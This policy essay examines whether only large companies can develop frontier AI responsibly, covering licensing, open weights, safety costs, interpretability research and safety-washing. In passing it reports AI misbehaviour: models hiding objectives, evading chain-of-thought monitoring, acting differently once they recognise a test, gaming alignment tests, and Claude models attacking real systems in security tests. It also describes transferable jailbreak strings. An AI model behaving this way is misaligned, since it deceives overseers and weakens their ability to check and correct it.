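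The bet depends on the "if", because a new frontier developer adds to the competition and so could bring dangerous systems sooner. The argument is about how careful a developer is, and Anthropic does not mention size in it. When Anthropic was founded, it was much smaller than Google or OpenAI, the developers it wanted to influence, so enforcing the strong form of the argument for large companies at the time would have kept it out.

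Anthropic came closer to a claim about size in a March 2023 essay on its core views about AI safety. It argued that many serious problems may appear only in models approaching human ability, so researchers need an institution that can work with large models and puts safety first. This only partly supports the premise about size, because researchers could also work with someone else's model.

A few weeks later, Anthropic made a blunter claim about size to investors. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, it predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This prediction is about how hard it is to compete and does not involve safety.

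By January 2026, Amodei was telling lawmakers to go easy on small companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wanted rules to be as simple as possible and to "impose the least burden necessary". Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, highlights Amodei's description of Anthropic's efforts to exempt "smaller companies unlikely to produce frontier models", and adds that startups dispute how much of the burden such exemptions spare them. Amodei's wording assumes that small companies will rarely reach the frontier, which is a prediction rather than a recommendation.

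### Altman's licensing proposal

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could take away the license of a company that broke its safety standards. It would test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers, and independent auditors would check compliance.

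Altman also said that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects. Six days later OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licenses or audits. The requirement would thus depend on the model's capability rather than the developer's size, so a startup would need a license for a frontier model, but a large company that made only less capable models would not. Altman made neither form of the argument, because he did not say that a small applicant should be refused a license or that a large one deserved leniency.

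When Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of the industry, Altman said he expected only a few companies to be able to build the most advanced models, and that he saw both benefits and dangers in that. One benefit was that officials would have fewer companies to watch closely, but he added that there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice. This is the closest OpenAI's public statements in this period come to the strong form of the argument. But the benefit he named was easier supervision, and one of those few companies could be small.

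A month later, at an event in Delhi, an investor asked whether a team with $10 million could build something comparable to OpenAI's models. Altman answered that competing with OpenAI in training such models was "totally hopeless", but that people should try anyway. He was talking about money and skill, as Anthropic had in its fundraising document, and did not suggest that the team would be irresponsible.

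Critics immediately connected safety rules with company size. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who testified beside Altman, favored regulation but warned that burdensome rules could keep small companies out while accomplishing little. In July, Jeremy Howard (2023) made the fullest objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to a white paper on frontier regulation, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Howard argued that under a licensing system, a newcomer would need permission before it could match the best existing model. Employees of licensed companies could use the full model to build the next one faster, while everyone else had only a restricted service. He also argued that the licensing board would be an obvious target for capture by the companies it regulated.

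Howard's argument concerns the effects of a license. He quoted no company claiming that only large firms deserved one, but his argument doesn't depend on such a claim, because a rule can concentrate an industry whatever its supporters say. He also thought that about $100 million was enough to develop powerful models, which many corporations and most governments could afford. If he was right, licensing could make developers scarce when cost alone had not.

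### Open-weight models and the companies that argue the reverse

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it after discovering a danger. In July 2023 Amodei told the same Senate subcommittee that the growing scale of open models was leading down a dangerous path. Anthropic sells access to its models without releasing their weights, so it stands to gain if officials agree. But his concern was about how companies of any size release their models, and Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models, was far larger than Anthropic.

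In October 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying to capture AI regulation. He wrote that if their warnings succeeded, a small number of companies would control the technology. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 letter that open models would be safer because many people could examine them, and that they would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. He acknowledged that open models also served Meta's interests. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI, and it never wanted to depend on a competitor's platform again, as it had on Apple's.

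Even Zuckerberg's argument for openness relies on large organizations. He expected governments and large institutions to hold off malicious users because they would run the same models on much more computing power. On this view, small developers can safely have powerful models only if large, well-equipped organizations defend everyone else. A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. OpenAI, meanwhile, was becoming more open. Altman said in January 2025 that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and it released two open-weight models that August.

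Nvidia has an even plainer interest in there being many AI developers, because it makes most of the chips they use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in Paris in June 2025 that developers who want AI to be safe should work in the open. He may be right that outside scrutiny finds mistakes, but each new company that trains a model is also a potential Nvidia customer.

Two smaller developers objected on different grounds. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, told the *Guardian* in October 2023 that talk of doomsday distracted from more immediate harms such as misinformation. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, argued the following month that European law should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models. Both companies had much less money than OpenAI, so rules on models would have been a greater financial burden for them. Despite its commitment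 to openness, Mistral released its most capable model, Mistral Large, without the weights in February 2024 and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

How a company makes its money predicts its position on AI safety rules better than its size does. Support for these rules doesn't simply divide large companies from small ones. Meta and Nvidia were already very large when they argued against concentration, and IBM's representative at the May 2023 hearing wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than a licensing agency.

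### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software and could help attackers exploit such flaws. It instead gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had an equally capable tool. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software received access.

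In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water, health care and communications, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic also warned that many other companies might have models of the same class within six to twelve months and might release them without similar safeguards. It was offering defenders a head start, and was evidently not claiming that only it could build such a model.

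The release of Mythos fits neither form of the argument, because a company may decide who can use its product and does not have to ask officials for anything to withhold it. The release did favor large organizations. A fix by Microsoft or Google protects far more people than one by a small software company, which is a good reason to start with them, but the largest firms got the best tool first while smaller competitors waited. Some recipients are also Anthropic's business allies. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. All four were among the first to get Mythos, but they also run or supply much of the world's computing, so the overlap does not prove favoritism. An official could learn more by asking how Anthropic chose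 the recipients and whether any applicant with important software to protect had to wait.

Later that April, Altman published OpenAI's new principles and took nearly the opposite tone. He wrote that either a few companies would control superintelligence or people would hold it in a decentralized way, and that OpenAI thought the second outcome much better. "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone," he added. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) repeated the pledge against concentrated power. But billions of people could use OpenAI's models and still depend on OpenAI, and The Decoder, a news site, noticed that Altman had left out one obvious way to decentralize power, having many competing providers.

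The principles also cover the company's size. Altman attributed OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, made while its revenue was relatively small, to a belief in universal prosperity. He argued that more infrastructure would make AI cheaper for everyone. This argument for size is based on price and abundance rather than safety. On safety, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Such cooperation among competitors could require the leniency described in the weak form of the argument. The principles omit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project.

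### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that want to sell shares to the public must describe their business in a registration statement, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is therefore a useful check on the company's other claims. Its cover presents the company's legal form as a sign of its commitment to safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, but the founders' special share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which makes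 it a weaker guarantee than the cover suggests.

Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses, because businesses value trust and reliability. This claim that safety gives a company a competitive advantage weakens the case for leniency. It probably holds better for reliability, which customers notice every day, than for precautions against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

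Anthropic warned in the filing's risk factors that its public stance on AI regulation could bring political backlash, investigations and stricter enforcement than competitors face, but said it expected to keep speaking out, Stanciuc reported. Lawyers list remote risks along with likely ones in such sections, partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, but this risk had already materialized. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company looking only for protection from competitors would have chosen a less risky way to get it.

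Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned might decline, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). This qualifies the founding argument, since a safety-focused developer is only as useful as its ability to tell whether its models are safe. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that a catastrophe might cause more damage than any single insurer, or perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. A large developer's ability to pay for its mistakes is therefore a limited protection for the public, because by Anthropic's own account the worst mistakes could cost more than anyone can pay.

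Mowshowitz, who takes catastrophic risk seriously, thought the filing played down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company commits to admitting outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. It also tells investors that it will lose to its competitors if it fails to use AI to build better AI. An investor would find this position reassuring, and it is consistent with what Amodei tells governments about competition. Much of Anthropic's promised caution therefore depends on an agreement that it does not yet have.

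### Who has actually made the argument

The claim that only large firms can build advanced AI responsibly does not appear in OpenAI's Charter, its 2019 case for raising money, Altman's testimony or his 2026 principles, or in Anthropic's account of why it exists. Altman's remark about having fewer companies to watch comes closest, followed by Anthropic's view that safety researchers need an institution able to work with large models.

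Critics regularly attribute this argument to AI companies. Huang did so most explicitly at an event in Paris, when he said that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it", and so expensive that nobody else should. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and Amodei later called Huang's version an outrageous lie. The public statements support Amodei. Howard and LeCun argued more carefully that the companies' proposals would leave AI in a few hands, whatever the companies intended. By June 2026 the accusation was so familiar that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, which reported Amodei's call for binding rules, also predicted that critics would repeat it.

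AI companies have a clearer record of supporting the weak form of the argument, that safety may require rivals to cooperate. OpenAI accepted this reasoning in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with a safer project, and again in 2019, when it offered to merge with one, but it didn't ask the government for anything either time. Amodei's September 2026 plan for an agreed slowdown did include a request. The companies are asking for permission to cooperate, so an official who refutes the claim that only large companies can be trusted will be answering the critics' version of the argument.

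## Whether safety research needs a large company

Frontier models are expensive to build, but the safety argument for large companies holds only if small companies, universities and government institutes cannot do the research. That is true of only some safety research, because different kinds need very different resources.

### What different kinds of safety work require

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model while it produces an answer, often needs only an open-weight model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can read and change the model's internal values. Researchers can also use open models to study how people get around safeguards. In 2023, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University used small open-weight models to find strings of characters that got the models to answer harmful requests. Many of these strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI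 and Google, whose weights the team had never seen.

A free model still needs computers to run it, and the biggest open-weight models have trillions of parameters. Some experiments also involve training. For example, researchers might train several copies of a model in different ways and compare them to learn whether a training method makes models more deceptive. A university can afford that with a small model but not with one near the frontier. Amodei argued in August 2026 that open-weight models are nowhere near enough to stop AI from concentrating power, because they shift it toward whoever has the most computing power and chips. Access to computing power limits research too, although researchers with enough money can rent it.

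Outsiders need the owner's permission to test an unreleased model, study how its training shaped it, or observe what it does inside the company.

User data is even harder to share, because it consists of other people's conversations. It is also where size helps most directly. Suppose one conversation in ten million reveals a new kind of dangerous behavior. A developer with 100 million conversations a day will see about ten examples a day, while one with 100,000 will see about one every 100 days. OpenAI described research of this kind, a search for unknown misalignment in real-world use, in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce AI risks. But this advantage depends on the number of users, and a company can have many users without being rich.

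All of this work needs skilled people, and large companies can pay them more than universities can. But many outsiders want to do it. OpenAI also told the institute that it had offered $2 million in grants for independent research on AI and mental health, and had received more than 1,000 applications. That is less than $2,000 per application. Many of the proposals may have been poor, but a lack of money seems to limit outside research more than a lack of interest does.

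### Safety staff and spending

A company that says safety is expensive should be able to say what it costs. The Future of Life Institute asked each developer roughly how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't give their sizes, and Google DeepMind gave no headcount.

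Even Z.ai's number is hard to use. The company described the team's job as immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing safeguards, while OpenAI's list included longer-term work on interpretability and on detecting deception. One company's count of "safety staff" could easily be ten times another's because each chose what to include.

The developers' survey answers do not give annual budgets for their own safety research either. The institute did not ask for them, and it noted that companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights from theft. The claim that small firms cannot afford safety work therefore depends on costs that large firms have not published in a comparable form.

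### A fixed cost of $50 million

Size could still matter if safety research costs the same for companies of any size. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safety program costs every frontier developer $50 million a year, however many customers it has. A company with $100 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on the program, and a company with $500 million would spend 10 percent. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The same program would cost it less than 0.1 percent of its annual revenue.

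This argument for scale assumes that every company has to repeat the whole program. Suppose $40 million of the cost goes into discovering methods and $10 million into applying them to a company's own models. Once someone publishes the methods, every other company pays only the $10 million.

| Annual revenue | Share spent repeating the whole program | Share spent applying published methods |
|---|---|---|
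| $100 million | 50% | 10% |
| $500 million | 10% | 2% |
| $68 billion | 0.07% | 0.01% |

Sharing discoveries also reduces total spending. Ten developers that each ran the whole program would together spend $500 million a year. If one made the discoveries and all ten applied them, they would spend $140 million.

The result depends heavily on how the cost divides between discovery and application. If discovery took only $10 million and application took $40 million, publication would help a small company much less. Some work has to be repeated for each model, because a test result for one model is weak evidence about the next. Other costs, such as monitoring conversations for misuse, grow with the number of users, so they fall more evenly on large and small companies. Nobody outside the companies can tell which division is closer to the actual one without published budgets.

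Revenue may also be a poor measure of what a young AI company can afford, because such companies spend their investors' money. If a startup has raised $1 billion to train a frontier model, a $50 million safety program adds 5 percent to the cost. The startup can probably persuade the investors who fund the training to fund the safety program too. The fixed cost would be a much greater obstacle to a company training a $20 million model, but such a model is less likely to need the whole program.

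Someone still has to pay for the discoveries. A large developer has some reason to, since it has more to lose if its models misbehave, but governments and charities can also do it. OpenAI told the institute that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, had committed $25 billion to curing disease and to what it calls AI resilience, which includes independent testing and basic safety research. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year, but it did not say how much would go to safety. Because the foundation's wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI, a defender of scale could fairly point out that a large company's success can pay for outside research.

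### What outsiders have done

In 2023, the British government created the organization that became the UK AI Security Institute, with an initial £100 million. The institute, which has no model to sell, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and publishes its own research. A medium-sized country could evidently afford a serious program without owning a frontier developer, although the institute depends on developers for access to their models.

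METR, a small nonprofit that tests AI models independently, published its best-known research in March 2025. It measured the length of software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. METR found that the length of tasks AI models could complete with about a 50% success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The research required working models and a large set of tasks that people had timed, but METR didn't need to see inside the models. Companies and governments now use this measure to describe AI progress.

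Universities and nonprofits also contribute people to work that no single developer could do credibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had contributors from Oxford, Berkeley and the Alan Turing Institute, among others, and the UK AI Security Institute supplied its secretariat. The report reviews other people's evidence, so writing it required expertise and independence more than computing power, though it could cover only published work.

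Outsiders have a harder time when they need something from a developer. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI and Meta said that for tests before release they had given some evaluators a version of the model without its training to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind said it had switched off the relevant safety filters. None of the three reported giving evaluators permission to retrain the model or to read or change its internal values, the two deeper kinds of access the survey listed. Evaluators could therefore learn a good deal about what a model would do but had less chance to learn why.

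They also worked under time limits and confidentiality agreements. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave its evaluators lasted more than two weeks. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its own safety reports. METR, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute have all published findings under these arrangements, and METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. The same restrictions would apply to a university with a billion-dollar endowment.

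### Two findings about neurons

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 allow an unusually direct comparison between an outside company and a frontier developer, because both address similar questions about the internal workings of language models.

A language model contains millions of units called neurons. Each one produces a number, its activation, which affects the rest of the model. Researchers once hoped to understand models by working out what each neuron responded to, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that models save space by representing unrelated concepts with the same neurons. They began to train a second model to separate the concepts in the first, which takes extra computing power and may introduce errors.

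In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was mostly wrong. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and studied Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90 percent of these had one main job. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

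In November his colleagues published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to write a short description of what made each neuron in another open Qwen model activate. Given only the description, a second AI model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92 percent of activations in most of the Qwen model's neurons raised its errors in predicting text by only 2.9 percent.

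Anthropic published its related finding on November 23 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In one example, the same neuron activated for two unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases it pushed the model toward the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

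Goodfire's 90 percent and Anthropic's 1 percent measure different things. Cammarata estimated how many functions a neuron has in total, while Shone and Dunlap estimated how often it performs two unrelated functions at once. The John neuron, for example, might have several functions but rarely perform unrelated ones together. But both results suggest that individual neurons are more useful than most researchers had believed, and Goodfire published first.

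Anthropic's example matters for the argument about size because it came from Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model made by Meta. A second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), also used open-weight models to test whether neurons could help with practical safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than detectors trained on labeled examples. An outsider could have done this research, though Jasmine Shone, the first author, did it in a fellowship program at Anthropic.

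The method may also lower the cost of entry, since it uses the model's own neurons and avoids training a second model. AI agents can do much of the labor, and anyone can rent them. On November 28, less than three weeks after the Goodfire paper, a group posting as inneratom-ai published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), which tested that paper's claim about weak activations on 23 open models. In the four main model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The biggest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 20 times as many neurons per word or word fragment as the smallest. A larger model might therefore still be harder to understand even if each neuron is fairly simple, which qualifies Goodfire's claim.

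Goodfire is small compared with Anthropic, but it raised $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. Cammarata learned the field partly at OpenAI, and the models in these studies came from Alibaba, Meta and Google. Large companies therefore supplied some of the money, training and materials for this outside research without having to run it.

### The best case for scale

Open-weight models are poor substitutes when the question is about a particular new model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but regretted that outsiders don't know whether its techniques apply to models whose designs are secret. The blogger thought at least some of the techniques probably do, and Anthropic's researchers can check this on their own models.

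Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why access to a model's internals matters more than it used to. Developers often watch for trouble by reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that one of its newer models is harder to monitor in this way than an older one. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers will have to look for warning signs in the models' internal activations. That work requires access to the model's internals and has to be done before the model is widely used. An outsider who studies a similar open-weight model several months later may produce better science but will be too late to affect the release.

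Lindsey's team also investigates incidents. Claude models have attacked real computer systems during security tests, including one run by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. Working from outside the company, the institute replayed that scenario with different instructions and made the valuable finding that telling the model its target was real did not reduce the attacks. But Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which a developer can look for in the model's activations. The developer can also search the training data for a cause, then retrain the model to see whether the behavior goes away.

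Security is another argument for doing safety research inside the company that developed the model. The weights of a frontier model are worth stealing, and every outside laboratory with a copy is another place a thief could get them. A developer can reduce this risk by letting visiting researchers work on its own computers, but it has to supervise them, and its own employees will still start sooner and know the model better.

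The claim that safety research needs a large company is partly true. Some of the most urgent research has to be done at or with the company that owns the model, and that company will usually be large because training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, not because safety research is expensive. A newcomer that managed to build a frontier model would have the same privileged access to its own model that Anthropic has to Claude. This is a good reason to require every frontier developer to do safety research, but not to keep the number of frontier developers small.

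### Whether richer companies do better

If safety depended mainly on money, the richest developers should have the best safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's index is the most convenient way to compare them. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3 and sorted them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as zero.

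The table gives those scores beside the ones from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. The last column shows the July grade for existential safety, which includes technical safety research and support for outside researchers.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ |
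| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

These scores give some support to the argument for scale. The three leaders all have billions of dollars to spend, and none of the smaller developers scored as much as 1 point in July. But scores vary widely among the wealthy companies. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, earn far more than Anthropic or OpenAI, yet both scored lower. Alibaba and xAI scored slightly lower than Z.ai, a much smaller company. In existential safety, Meta and Alibaba received the same F as Mistral.

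Anthropic's record is another weak test. Its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its score hardly moved between the two editions. The money may still have made a difference, because the institute added two indicators in July and its experts may expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous.

The low scores of the smaller companies are also weak evidence that safety is too expensive for them. Four of the nine developers (xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the survey. DeepSeek and Mistral also had not published a safety framework, though a company can write one without a large research department. On the index's web page, the Future of Life Institute lists a published framework among the improvements that would take "relatively modest effort". Mistral might have to spend more to improve its results on safety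 tests than to publish a framework.

The institute acknowledges that the main weakness of its method is its reliance on what companies choose to disclose. It cannot verify their claims, so a careful but secretive developer can look much like a careless one. The institute also has views of its own, and one of the 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. The index covers nine companies from three continents, a sample too small and varied to separate the effect of money from the effects of national law, the founders' beliefs or a habit of publishing. All nine train large general-purpose models, so the index offers no evidence about how a truly small laboratory would perform.

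## How to tell safety research from safety-washing

The Future of Life Institute grades companies largely on what they disclose, and a company that wants to look careful can disclose a great deal. An official judging a particular test result, promise or pause can learn more by asking five questions. Does the test measure danger? Did the company keep its word? Did it give anything up? Can outsiders check its claims? Does it also publish information that hurts it? One good answer is rarely enough, since a company can keep a worthless promise or give up a lot for a precaution that doesn't work.

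### Does the result measure danger or general capability?

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said that it had spent six months making the model safer. It reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content and 40 percent more likely to give factual responses. A model doesn't start refusing requests just because it becomes more capable, so the fall in forbidden content probably reflects deliberate safety work. But more capable models tend to get more facts right, and OpenAI would have wanted more accurate answers for its sales anyway.

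OpenAI had a partial answer to this objection. Its GPT-4 technical report gave results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at first, but much better after OpenAI trained it further on people's ratings of its answers. So the gain did not come simply from building a bigger model, although the same training also made the product more pleasant to use.

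In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) proposed a general way to separate progress in safety from progress in capability. They collected the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model that does well on one such test usually does well on the others, so they could combine each model's scores into a single capability score, using principal component analysis. This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the models' test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on a safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

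The measure of agreement, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 when the rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If no two models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models have the same order in both rankings, except that the top two have swapped places. Two models have moved by one rank each, so Σd² is 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

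Scores on TruthfulQA and on ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, both had correlations with capability of just over 0.8. A company that did no safety work could therefore still expect its next, more capable model to score better on either test. The results also depended on the choice of measurement, since one common way of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy followed capability closely, while another hardly did. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the more capable models scored as more dangerous.

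These figures describe models that are now obsolete, but anyone with new scores can repeat the calculation. A property with a high correlation can still be important; people are better off with truthful models, for example. But the correlation weakens the case for leniency, because customers already pay for an improvement that comes with every better product.

Later work exposed a problem this method cannot detect. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model was also more likely to recognize that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

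Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, has a similar worry about the alignment scores that companies publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she wrote that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests. Anthropic concedes part of this point in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which lists among the limitations of its analysis that the company's models might recognize tests more often than it believed. An official should ask how a model behaved when it had no reason to think anyone was testing it, as well as how its score compares with its general capability.

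### Was the promise kept?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune soon reported, citing several people familiar with the work, that the team had never received the promised share.

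Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That August he restated the pledge as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This changed the promise, because the original announcement concerned one research effort, while "safety efforts" could include the filters that OpenAI runs on its products every day.

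The original pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team would get 20 over four years. If the company's use doubled every year, from 100 units in the first to 800 in the fourth, it would use 1,500 in all, and the team's share would be 1.3 percent. Without an account of who used the computers and for what, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company has kept even the later version.

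Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a harder case, since the company changed its promise in public. The policy ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. The second, in October 2024, gave the company more flexibility and extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to stop the most sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. But it also released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than before, as a precaution, without having established that the model required them.

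The biggest change came with version 3 in February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic removed the requirement to pause or delay training when a model's abilities exceeded the company's safety controls. The policy now relies much more on regular risk reports. Anthropic has kept revising it. The August *Risk Report* lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company reviews and redacts the reports.

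Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included version 3 in a list of grievances that October. He also objected to Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which he said put no binding limits on how the company uses its models internally. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, because a company writing rules in 2023 could not know which tests would still be useful in 2026, and a developer that paused alone might only let a less careful one take the lead. But if Anthropic always meant its promise to depend on what competitors did, it should have said so plainly from the start.

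Changing a rule openly is more honest than ignoring it, but an official who accepts a safety framework as a reason for leniency is relying on a document that the company can rewrite. The pressure to rewrite it will be greatest when following it becomes expensive. Officials can usefully compare the policy in force when a company asked for trust with the one in force when a dangerous model was ready. Defenders of voluntary policies also say that these policies make precautions familiar, which helps governments require them later. That benefit can survive even if the company loosens its own rules, but it doesn't justify relying on the company in the meantime.

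### Did it cost anything?

Companies lose little by saying that AI development should slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic's call for a global mechanism to slow development was genuine. He thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". A company can best answer such a charge by giving up something valuable.

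Amodei announced a sacrifice of this kind on November 30, 2026, when he said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

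The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a pause in AI research and development, estimated that the six-week delay would give the public a median of two to three extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes this as a slight underestimate. The gain is probably small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use everything its researchers have learned since November, so it makes up most of the lost time.

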